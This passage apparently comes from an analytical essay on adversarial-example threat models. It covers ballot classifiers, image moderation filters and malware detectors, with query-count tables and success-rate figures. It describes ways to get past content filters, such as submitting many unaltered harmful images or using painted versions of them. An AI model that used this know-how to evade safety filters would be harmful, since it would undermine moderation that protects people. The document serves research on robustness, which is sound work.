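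Suppose one candidate leads another by 45% to 43%, and 12% of voters leave the race blank. The attack works on 10% of ballots, and 30% of voters whose ballots come back submit them again unchanged. The trailing candidate rises to 44.2% and the leader falls to 43.65%, which reverses the result. (This example follows one by Mahmood and colleagues, whose vote shares and blank ballots add up to only 93%.) If the leader had started ahead by 51% to 49%, with no blank votes, the same attack would leave the leader ahead by 49.5% to 49%. A robust accuracy of 90% could therefore be too low in one election and high enough in another.

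The attacker's change also has to survive printing and scanning, which weakened it drastically. About 99% of attacks still worked on the most vulnerable model, a simple linear classifier, but no imperceptible change worked on the most resistant models.

Online services often process images too. When Shi and colleagues compressed their altered images as JPEG files, the attack success rate on realistic requests fell from 78.4% to 71.2%. Blurring lowered it to 67.0% and smoothing to 61.4%. The images don't appear to have been designed to withstand this processing, so an attacker who expected it might do better. We would need to treat the processing and the classifier as one system to measure the boundary distance that matters to the operator.

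An attack may also need a change larger than the distance to the boundary, especially for text, because it must meet other requirements besides getting past the filter. A harmful picture must still show what the attacker wants people to see, and a language model's answer must still be useful.

### Attackers who can make large changes

In "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research", Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could detect, but didn't find a compelling one. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result. Spammers create images from scratch, and someone who wants to post objectionable pictures can choose any picture with the right content.

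A small ε covers only a few of the options available to such attackers. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable but usually a large change in both the L2 and L-infinity norms. UnsafeBench showed that painted versions of harmful photographs can also get past filters.

An attacker who can choose the starting picture may not need to alter it at all. In the *Old Tricks, New Models* tests, OpenAI's moderation service missed 8.8% of unaltered images from a pornography dataset. If any picture of this kind would serve, and if misses were independent, the chance that at least one of N pictures gets through would be

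1 − (1 − 0.088)^N.

This is 60% for ten pictures and 90% for 25. The filter's ordinary error rate therefore matters more to this attacker than how far a particular picture is from the boundary. A filter that resisted small changes but missed more unaltered pictures would be easier for this attacker to get past.

Carlini and colleagues agree that limits on pixel changes match real threats poorly, but they defend studying them. They argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. On this view, robustness at a small ε is necessary for security but not sufficient. The printed ballots are a partial exception, because printing and scanning can remove a change that would have worked on a digital image.

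Keeping the changes small matters more when the attacker wants to cause false alarms. The harmless pictures altered by Shi and colleagues have to look normal to the people who share them. These people never see the originals, so the altered pictures can differ visibly from them as long as nothing looks suspicious. A budget based on whether people notice something odd could be quite different from 8/255.

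### Nearby boundaries that take many queries to find

The gradient for a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 components. An attacker with the model's weights can calculate them all in one backward pass, but an attacker without the weights has to infer them from many queries. Carlini and colleagues report that gradient-based searches with a perturbation limit of 8/255 generally finish in under 100 or 1,000 steps. Searches without gradients often need orders of magnitude more queries, and they consider it normal for one to need more than 100,000.

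The extreme case is an attacker who tries random changes and learns nothing from the failures. Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture lies at L2 distance 0.25 from a flat boundary. A random change of length R crosses it with a probability of about

Φ(−0.25 · √3,072 / R).

The table shows the chance that at least one random change succeeds, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

| Length of each change, R | Success within 1,000 tries | Success within 100,000 tries |
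|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 4 | 23% | practically 100% |
| 5 | 94% | practically 100% |

An attacker with the gradient would succeed at a distance of 0.25. With 1,000 blind tries, the success rate is still close to zero at a distance of 3, twelve times as far, but rises above 90% at 5. Increasing the number of tries to 100,000 only lowers the distance needed for a 50% chance of success from about 4.3 to 3.2.

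Practical searches without gradients do much better because they use each result to choose the next query. With fewer queries, though, they can end up finding larger changes, as Carlini and colleagues describe for one method. With a fixed query budget, success can therefore keep rising as ε increases well beyond the boundary distance.

Distance to the decision boundary is hard to infer from query counts alone. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that two gradient-free searches succeeded against its defended malware classifier 24.3% and 18.7% of the time, using an average of 2,847 and 1,923 queries respectively. A few thousand queries is a short search by the standards of Carlini and colleagues. The files on which these searches failed may be far from the boundary, or a longer search might have succeeded.
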